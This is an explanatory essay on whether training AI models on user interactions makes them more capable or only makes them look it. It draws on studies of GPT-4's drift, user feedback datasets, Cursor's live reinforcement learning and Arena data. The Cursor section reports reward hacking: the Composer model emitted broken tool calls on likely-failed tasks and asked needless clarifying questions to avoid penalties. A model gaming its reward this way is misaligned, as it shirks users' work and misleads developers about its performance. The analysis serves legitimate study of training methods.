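# Whether training AI models on user interactions makes them more capable or only makes them look it

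## What it means for a model to look more capable and to be more capable

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their chatbots and coding assistants on such models. These products record the prompts people type, the ratings they give answers, the response they pick when shown two, and the suggested edits they keep or discard. Developers train later versions of their models on some of this user interaction data.

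Suppose a developer does that and releases the result. Users find the new version smarter, rate it higher, and complain less about its well-known blunders. It also scores better on a test that the developer built from typical requests. None of this shows whether it would do better on a task unlike anything those users ask for, because their experience and the test cover only the kinds of requests they make.

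Apparent capability is how capable a model seems, judging by users' experience, their ratings, or tests that resemble their requests. General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of tasks, including kinds its training did not target. The developer in the example has good evidence that apparent capability went up, but almost no evidence about general capability.

### Four things that can rise on their own

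When users call a model smarter, at least four different changes could lie behind the word.

- Approval, meaning that people like the answers more. Better answers raise it, but so can a warmer tone, a tidier layout or a readiness to agree with the user.
- Success on common requests. If thousands of people ask for the same sort of spreadsheet formula, training on their conversations can make the model good at that formula.
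- Reliability in showing an ability the model already has. A model that solves some kind of problem in four attempts out of ten can already solve it. Getting it to nine out of ten is worth a lot to the user and may involve no new ability at all. (Researchers call the business of drawing out an existing ability elicitation.)
- Success on unfamiliar tasks, the kind that neither the users nor the developer had in view.

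Only success on unfamiliar tasks is direct evidence of general capability. A user can't tell from a single good answer how the model changed. When a user gets a working database query for the first time, the model may have trained on many such queries, may always have been able to write them but used to stop at a sketch, or may now reason better about everything.

Psychologists and AI evaluators draw a related distinction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Training on user data can clearly change propensities, but the extent to which it also changes what a system can do is disputed.

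### How post-training works

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model responds. Most training on user data happens in this second stage.

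Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts and good responses to them, then adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. A corrected answer from a user's conversation can be one of these responses.

A reward model is a separate model that estimates how much people will like a response. Developers train it on preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person preferred. It takes in a prompt and a response and produces a number, r. In the usual recipe, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

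1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training fits the numbers to the recorded choices. Two responses with equal numbers have a 50% chance each; a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If people regularly pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher number.

In reinforcement learning, the main model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward signal, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more frequent. The reward signal can come from a reward model, which pushes training towards what people approved of, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Both allow reward hacking, which is raising the reward signal in a way that does not serve its purpose.

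### Three meanings of general intelligence

"General capability" leans on an older and more disputed phrase, general intelligence, and people who use that phrase have different things in mind.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to acquire skill at new tasks. Measuring skill alone is misleading, on this account, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and handles a new situation by retrieving the nearest stored one. With enough entries, the table can master any video game, but it generalises no better with a billion entries than with a thousand.

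The example applies to user data because the requests that millions of people type every day are a very good way to fill such a table. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation (new instances of known tasks) from broad generalisation, which covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developer did not foresee, and from extreme generalisation, which extends to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A stricter standard, "developer-aware" generalisation, counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developer has encountered it, so fewer situations count as new when the developer has studied user logs.

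The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, credits reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with some ability to adapt to new tasks. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, had concluded in 2019 that deep learning systems managed only local generalisation. But the foundation also describes a newer way to raise a model's score that need not make it better at adapting to new tasks. A developer can have a model generate puzzles resembling those on a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the training puzzles closely cover the range of possible puzzles. The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or design, with its first two puzzle tests. Part of the evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' own number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned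 neither the tests nor the code.

The foundation's third test puts the player in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. It compares the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first encounter with the number people need, so it rewards learning something new efficiently. The score still doesn't reflect the model alone because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, the intelligence a tester credits to a model depends on the harness, the software built around it.

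A second meaning of general intelligence is breadth of performance. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn against mistaking workarounds for breadth. For example, retrieving facts from a database can hide a model's lack of a memory that grows with experience. They also acknowledge that the total score could mislead, since a system could reach 90% and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

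Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though their list is somewhat different. They report a profile of each system's strengths and weaknesses, comparing it with a broad sample of adults on held-out tests, whose items developers kept out of training. This matters because a system that has already seen solutions to a test can score well on it for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

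The third meaning comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a common factor summarizes that tendency statistically. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this tradition refers to the correlations between abilities, not simply their number. A common factor describes a whole set of test-takers, so studying one model's update is not enough to identify it.

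The choice of definition can change whether a claim about capability holds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies competing definitions to the claim that current systems already are artificial general intelligence because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on psychometric profiles or on acquiring skills. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence about AI replacing labour. The particular verdicts carry limited weight because they are one author's scoring of evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the definitions do lead to different conclusions.

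Definitions of capability can also disagree about a model trained on user data. Suppose a developer trains a model on a year of office workers' conversations, and it becomes much better at forty kinds of letter, spreadsheet and summary but stays the same at everything else. It is more capable on a measure of breadth that includes such work. On Chollet's measure, it is more capable only if it can now learn a new kind of task from fewer examples. A psychometrician would notice that the model's other scores hadn't improved. These assessments would agree more about a model that had learned from users' corrections to check its own work, and then made fewer mistakes in chemistry and law as well.

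General capability, as defined above, is breadth across tasks, some of which must lie outside what the training targeted. This condition draws partly on Chollet. Under that definition, the forty office skills contribute little to general capability.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute from 2023 shows how easily a change in behaviour can be mistaken for a change in capability. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version labelled 97.6% of them correctly and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many users had already been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm it.

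In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. Even when GPT-4 wrote out its working, it mostly didn't do the checks it described. For 19997, it listed the possible divisors up to 139, then said that none of them divided the number without trying any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, as a simplified explanation, that fine-tuning might have exposed one version to more questions about primes and the other to more about composites.

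Their conclusion that all the versions tested, including two of the older GPT-3.5, were equally bad at the task is slightly overstated. Their composites were harder than ordinary ones, because each was a product of two primes and they had excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not help. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composites to their own test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, about the same as the June version. The March version was doing more than that, since its transcripts show it rejecting 16450 as even and 9175 as a multiple of 5, though they also show it stating incorrectly that 3 does not divide 4323.

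A second test suggests that the June version still had that modest skill but had stopped showing it. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Here is GPT-4's accuracy with and without an instruction to think step by step.

| Version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
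| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version was, if anything, a little better. With it, the March version wrote out its working while the June version mostly gave only an answer, and the average response shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Most of the collapse therefore came from a change in how the model habitually responded. The figures give no reason to think the June version couldn't have carried out the steps if it had written them down, though they don't prove that it could.

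In the same study's code test, GPT-4 appeared to get much worse at programming when it had actually improved. The share of its programs that ran as delivered dropped from over 50% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judging site could not run. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% of the earlier version's.

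The same thing can also make a model look more capable. If OpenAI had released the two versions in the opposite order, accuracy on the original prime test would have risen from 2.4% to 97.6%, and it would have been natural to credit the training in between with teaching the model some number theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that, as a general rule, chatbots acquire their capabilities in pre-training, and fine-tuning brings those capabilities out or suppresses them. This was a reasonable description in 2023 but is harder to defend now. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models without the reasoning step were still doing poorly on its first puzzle test in March 2026, while reasoning models, which developers produce largely through reinforcement learning, did far better. Post-training can evidently do more than adjust a default answer, though how much of the improvement is new ability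 remains in dispute.

### How people judge a whole model from one answer

Users judge a model from a handful of answers rather than a test on 500 numbers, and how capable it looks to them depends a good deal on how they form that judgment.

In a survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to get a certain question right. Respondents then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict.

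People generalise this way about each other. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an account of the research for general readers, reports that participants did quite well at predicting whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right. They did much worse with language models, whose abilities don't group together the way people's do. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players in a puzzle about a football team but failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

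A better model can do worse in use. An ordinary test fixes the questions in advance. It gives each question x a weight p(x), sets t(x) to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and adds up p(x)·t(x). In use, people choose the questions, so the weights depend on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who knows the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who believes the second is good at all mathematics, and divides the work equally among the three subjects, will get wrong answers a third of the time.

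The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the beliefs that people would be likely to form with the models' actual answers. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst for a user who insists on 99%. The gap at 99% is small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best-fitting model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the models are old. Still, the result is consistent with what Rambachan told MIT, that improving models can "almost trick people into thinking they will perform well on related questions".

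Over 10,000 random pairs of questions, people's predicted chance of revising a belief about a model was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the survey favoured pairs that were likely to change minds, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure. The difficulty of the question also mattered. People hardly change their view of how well a model knows chemistry when it correctly answers an easy question about colours, but they are more likely to change it when the model gets that question wrong.

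Suppose a developer uses complaints to find simple questions that a model notoriously gets wrong, and fixes a few of them. Such failures do the most damage to people's opinion of everything else the model does, so fixing them gives new users less reason to doubt its answers about chemistry, even if those answers have not improved. This is an inference from the survey, not one of its findings. Vafa and colleagues showed people single answers from unnamed models and did not study how people react when a failure they remember has been fixed. Those people might stay suspicious, or they might conclude that the whole model has improved.

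## How user interactions become training data

Suppose a shop owner with a free ChatGPT account asks for a spreadsheet formula that totals her sales by month. The formula leaves out December. She points this out, gets a corrected version, and leaves without rating either response. OpenAI may train a later model on that conversation, but what the model could learn from it depends on several steps before training.

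In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI tells users that training on their content makes its models better at solving their specific problems and also improves the models' "general capabilities and safety". Anthropic similarly told users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that their chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. Neither company gave figures in these documents to support its claim.

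### Which conversations developers may use

The shop owner probably never made a decision about training. On personal ChatGPT accounts (Free, Plus and Pro), the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is on unless the user switches it off, according to the company's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google also turns on a Gemini setting called Keep Activity by default for users aged 18 or over, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists training AI models among the uses of the saved activity. Audio and video from spoken conversations are not used for training unless the user opts in.

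Anthropic now makes users of its personal Claude plans choose whether their chats can be used for training, and describes this as giving them the choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic previously needed users to turn the setting on and may now use their data unless they turn it off. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 but left this control with users (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

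Business customers' data, unlike consumers', is excluded from training by default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, education and healthcare plans unless the customer opts in. The same applies to its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out the same rule for its commercial products, and Google promises not to train its models on the content of Workspace, its office software, without the customer's permission.

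These defaults skew the data toward personal use. A bank that does its risk analysis on an enterprise plan contributes nothing unless it agrees to, while recipes, cover letters and homework questions come in from personal accounts by the million. Many people also do paid work on personal accounts, so the data still includes professional tasks. But the mix depends on who left a setting on, and nobody chose it to cover the range of tasks a model might need to do.

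Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can let a company train on chats it otherwise couldn't use. If a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may use a conversation only if something in it prompts the user to click one of these buttons, but it may then train on the entire conversation. When a user with Keep Activity off gives feedback, Google collects the user's last 24 hours of chats along with it and may use them to develop its models. In Workspace, however, Google doesn't use feedback to train the models behind the product. Anthropic also treats feedback as permission to train, including feedback from commercial customers.

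If a user later opts out of training, Anthropic will leave their stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs already under way (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

Before training, the companies remove some identifying information. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive details. Such a filter would leave the formula conversation almost unchanged, but it could remove the details that made a question about a rare illness difficult. None of the companies has published figures on how often this happens.

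### People who read and score conversations

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Cox (2026) revealed this in September in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published on the news site 404 Media, using leaked internal documents and prompts from real users. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell them.

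Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. At Google, reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Given the shop owner's conversation, a careful reviewer could try the first formula on twelve months of figures, mark it wrong, and write one that works. The mark could help train a reward model, and the rewritten answer could serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning. This is a better signal than the user's silence, at least for tasks the reviewer can check. With a long legal argument or an unfamiliar proof, the reviewer may be no better than the user at telling a right answer from a convincing one.

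Cox presents this labour as an important and overlooked reason why the models improve. The internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic (less ready to flatter and agree). OpenAI's GPT-4o had become notorious for sycophancy. These aims concern what Burnell and colleagues call propensities. Meeting them could make ChatGPT much more pleasant and trustworthy without changing what it can do.

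### What each kind of signal leaves out

Human review is slow and costs money, so for most conversations developers have to get their training signal from what users do. Each kind of signal records something different and has gaps.

| Signal | What the developer records | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | One person's rating of one reply | Replies that nobody rated, and errors that the user didn't notice |
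| Pairwise vote | Which of two replies a person preferred | Whether either reply was any good |
| Follow-up message | What the user wrote next | The verdict of everyone who left without writing |
| Accepted edit | Whether the user kept the suggested code or text | Faults that come to light later |

A thumbs-down doesn't show why a user disliked a response, but some products ask for a reason. In the Workspace apps, for instance, a user can tick "not factually correct". This separates complaints about accuracy from complaints about tone, provided users know which they have.

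In the formula that developers use to train reward models on pairwise votes, the predicted choice depends only on r_A − r_B, the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a vote between two excellent proofs can look exactly like a vote between two worthless ones.

The shop owner's only feedback was her follow-up complaint about December. It is rich implicit feedback because it shows both that the first formula failed and how. Her silence after the second formula is much harder to interpret. She may have been satisfied, or she may have given up and added the column by hand. If the new formula breaks when her spreadsheet reaches a second year, she will find out long after the conversation has ended.

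### Learning from what users write next

Researchers have used two public collections of conversations to test how much a model can learn from users' follow-up messages. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, so it consists largely of everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and many of its users were testing the models rather than getting work done. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections.

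One study counted praise as positive feedback and four other kinds of response as negative: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to correct it, and asking for something the reply lacked. By this standard, feedback was common in the LMSYS conversations. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Positive feedback was rare. Satisfied users seldom say so, and a developer who relies on follow-up messages therefore learns far more about a model's failures than its successes.

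Negative feedback is also a very broad category. It includes requests like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", even though the user may have been happy with the plot and just thought of an improvement.

No developer can label millions of conversations by hand, so Liu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, do the labelling. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback according to the researchers' own labels, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. It did much better on short extracts that always ended in feedback. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but people disagree about these labels too. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently, and their agreement on the detailed categories was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

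Praise is rare, and it is also a flawed training signal. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read the examples, they found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS replies came from jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions. A developer who trains on praised replies without filtering them will include both good answers and replies that should have been refusals.

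Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They took conversations in which a reply had drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write a new reply. In one version it saw the complaint, and in another it saw only the original request. For comparison it also wrote new replies to randomly chosen requests. They tested an older approach as well, which makes praised replies more likely and criticised replies less likely. (In a related method, self-distillation, the model itself takes the place of the stronger teacher.)

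The researchers used two tests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, written to cover the common types of question in the LMSYS data. WildBench has longer and harder requests from the same source as WildChat, and the researchers used 500 of them. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations (higher is better).

| Extra training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
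| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised replies up, criticised replies down | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies after a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies after a complaint, complaint visible | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The last three rows all use the same teacher, so comparing them shows what the users' complaints added. Letting the teacher see the complaint helped both models on the short questions but hurt both on the longer ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Training on LMSYS conversations had similar results, except that seeing the complaint made no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench. Mistral's very large gain on WildBench came mostly from copying a stronger model, and it was largest when the requests were random and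 the complaints weren't used.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Complaints may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones, or a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow WildBench's explicit requests less closely. Another of their experiments fits the second explanation. They had a reward model compare the two kinds of new reply on LMSYS requests. Given only the original request, it scored the reply written with the complaint in view higher just 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of the time, which is still no better than chance. An answer fitted to one person's wish for labelled axes and a shorter title can look odd to other people who ask for a chart.

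The models in this study are small and old, and a large developer has far more conversations and better ways of filtering them. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that complaints teach a model general lessons. WildBench consists of real users' requests from the same source as the training conversations, so it should be a favourable test. Feedback didn't reliably help even there, which gives little reason to expect it to help with tasks that users never bring.

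### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published an unusually detailed account of training on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company applies reinforcement learning to Composer, its coding model, while programmers are working with it.

Software in the editor records how users respond to what Composer does. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions, converts the responses into a reward signal, and uses it to adjust the model's parameters. It then tests the resulting version, called a checkpoint, to make sure nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

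The cycle is short because feedback on an old version's behaviour is a poor guide to correcting a new one. With quick updates, the replies that users reacted to come from nearly the same model that the training adjusts. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress. One shop owner's complaint about December would have no noticeable effect unless thousands of others pushed the model in the same direction.

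Jackson and colleagues see live training as appealing because it uses real users. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments. A computer is easy to simulate, but a user is much harder, because people change their minds and leave many requirements unstated.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. The test used Composer 1.5 in Auto, the mode in which Cursor selects the model. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative. If they are, a hypothetical 5% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 4.84%.

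A well-run A/B test is good evidence that the new version caused the measured changes, but not that the model became more capable. An edit may survive because it is correct, because the model attempted a smaller change, or because the user hasn't yet found the bug in it. Dissatisfied messages may become rarer because the code is better or because the model better matches what Cursor's users like. A shorter delay means only that the product is faster. All of these results could come from a model that is better at winning approval, more practised at common requests, or more reliable in using skills it already had. The test also couldn't have detected improvement on unfamiliar tasks, because everyone in it was doing the kind of work that Cursor's users normally do. To detect that, Cursor would have to compare the old and new checkpoints on problems from outside its users' work, and Jackson and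 colleagues report no such comparison.

The tests that a checkpoint must pass before release don't fill the gap, because they are designed to detect losses rather than gains. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that scores on public coding tests correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. Public tests describe their tasks at length and usually require changing a few lines, while the median CursorBench task has a 390-character description and requires changing 181 lines. Some models can also reproduce the solutions to public tests from memory. These differences make CursorBench a better measure of how Composer will perform for Cursor's customers, but also a weak measure of how it would perform elsewhere.

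The same report contains stronger evidence of growing ability, but from a different kind of training. During its main reinforcement learning run, Composer 2 improved both its average result and its best result from several attempts at a task, so it was not just producing its existing solutions more consistently. The run used simulated sessions that Cursor had modelled on common uses of its product. Because the reward didn't come from live users, the improvement can't be credited to their feedback.

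### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's account is also valuable because it describes two cases of reward hacking that came out of the live loop.

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor's system originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so these calls could never receive a negative reward, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. The rewards are enough to explain this behavior, though Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Suppose that a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a genuine attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken tool call scores 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less frequent and broken tool calls more frequent. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

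The other hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It started to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured a risky edit over another question. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

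Either behavior could have improved the numbers while making Composer less useful. If a model edits only when the edit is sure to be right, users will keep a larger share of its edits, just as a surgeon who turns away difficult patients will have a better survival rate.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every part of the system that collects and scores the data can have a flaw. But they argue that the hacks are more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing to check that score against. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, which exposes the flaw in the reward function. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

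That last claim is true, but it applies only if the reward captures what users want, and both hacks happened because it did not. The argument also works better for tricks that annoy users than for tricks that please them. A programmer soon loses patience with an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may be delighted with tidy code that will corrupt a database three months later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so such code earns the same reward as sound code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model takes on longer jobs, because users will then judge finished work instead of a single edit. Users who can run the whole program will catch some faults that they would miss in the first hour after a single edit.

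## Learning the requests that many users make

Composer's reward hacks came from flaws in the reward. Training that works as intended can also make a model look more capable, because people keep asking for the same things. Thousands of shop owners want a formula that totals sales by month, and thousands more will want one next month. Last month's conversations are close to next month's, so a model trained on them will get more of next month's requests right.

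A model that can now write the formula for any shop's columns has really learned something, because it has done more than store one answer. Chollet calls this local generalisation. But how much more capable the model seems depends on how many people need that task done.

### Weighting success by use

Sort the requests that a model receives into types. For each type, let f be its share of all requests and s the share of those requests that the model gets right. Usage-weighted success, U, is the sum of f × s over all the types:

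U = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

U is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen request right, so it roughly reflects what users as a group experience. A plain average over request types would instead give a type that comes up once a month the same weight as one that comes up every minute.

In an invented example, a model receives a hundred types of request. Twenty common types make up 80% of the traffic, and the model succeeds on 70% of those requests. The other eighty types make up 20%, and it succeeds on 50% of those. U is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. The developer trains only on the common types, and success on them rises to 90%. The last column of the table shows the worse outcome if this training also damages performance on the rare types.

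| | Before training | After training | After training, with damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on the 20 common types | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Success on the 80 rare types | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Usage-weighted success | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Plain average over types | 54% | 58% | 34% |

Users see a 16-point improvement without the damage, while the plain average rises by 4 points and the rare types don't improve at all. With the damage, U still rises by 10 points, even though the model gets much worse at eighty of its hundred kinds of task. U would rise even if the model failed every rare request, because the common requests alone contribute 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

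A developer who watches U also has little reason to work on rare types. Raising success on all eighty of them by 20 points would lift the plain average from 54% to 70%, but U only from 66% to 70%. Each common type carries 4% of the traffic and each rare one 0.25%, so improving a common type raises U sixteen times as much as improving a rare one by the same amount. Favouring the common types is reasonable, since it leaves most users better off.

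The plain average doesn't measure general capability either, because it depends on how someone divides requests into types. If "spreadsheet formulas" is split into thirty types, spreadsheets count thirty times instead of once. All hundred types also came from the traffic, so neither figure covers tasks that no user brought.

### How often requests come back

Some of the best public figures on repeated prompts come from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. When the site sends a prompt to a company's model through the company's own API, the company can record it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Cohere, used Cohere's records in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed 197,217 single-prompt conversations that had reached the company's models between November 2024 and April 2025.

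Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Repetition within a month was more common. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the data by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles (pairs of answers put to a vote) from May to December 2024. About 25% of each day's prompts resembled a prompt from an earlier day. Arena counted looser matches than Singh and colleagues did, setting its similarity threshold at 0.7 where they required more than 0.95, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

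Many of the repeated prompts are uninteresting. About 2.1% of prompts were a version of "hi", and Arena removes duplicates of these before it calculates rankings. Some users ask several pairs of models the same question. Others ask stock test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These surge when a new model comes out, and developers can fix the answers to them one at a time.

However, both counts probably understate the repetition that matters for U. "My formula leaves out December" and "Why do my monthly totals stop at November?" may be different enough to count as two new prompts, but answering them takes the same skill. A model can therefore benefit from training on last month's prompts even if none of them recurs word for word.

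The traffic also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Chatbot Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose that in the invented example, the rare types grow from 20% of the traffic to 40% after the successful training. U falls from 82% to 74%, even though the model is as good at every type as before. Recent logs are therefore more useful to a developer than old ones, and a model can seem to users to have got worse when only their requests have changed.

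### Training a model on Arena's requests

If requests recur, training on them should help a model with later requests from the same people. It's less obvious whether it should help with anything else. Singh and colleagues tested for both effects by fine-tuning a small, seven-billion-parameter model that Cohere uses as the base for its Command models.

They trained it three times from the same base, each time for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The runs differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena battles: none, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data. Because the budget was fixed, each Arena example replaced one from this collection.

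Then they gave the three models two tests. The first, ArenaHard, consists of 500 difficult English prompts selected from those that Arena's users had submitted. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The second, MMLU, was the test of transfer. It is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

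| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

When 70% of the training data came from Arena, the win rate more than doubled and the model performed about as well as Meta's, but its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains from Arena data are "highly specific" and do not generalise more broadly.

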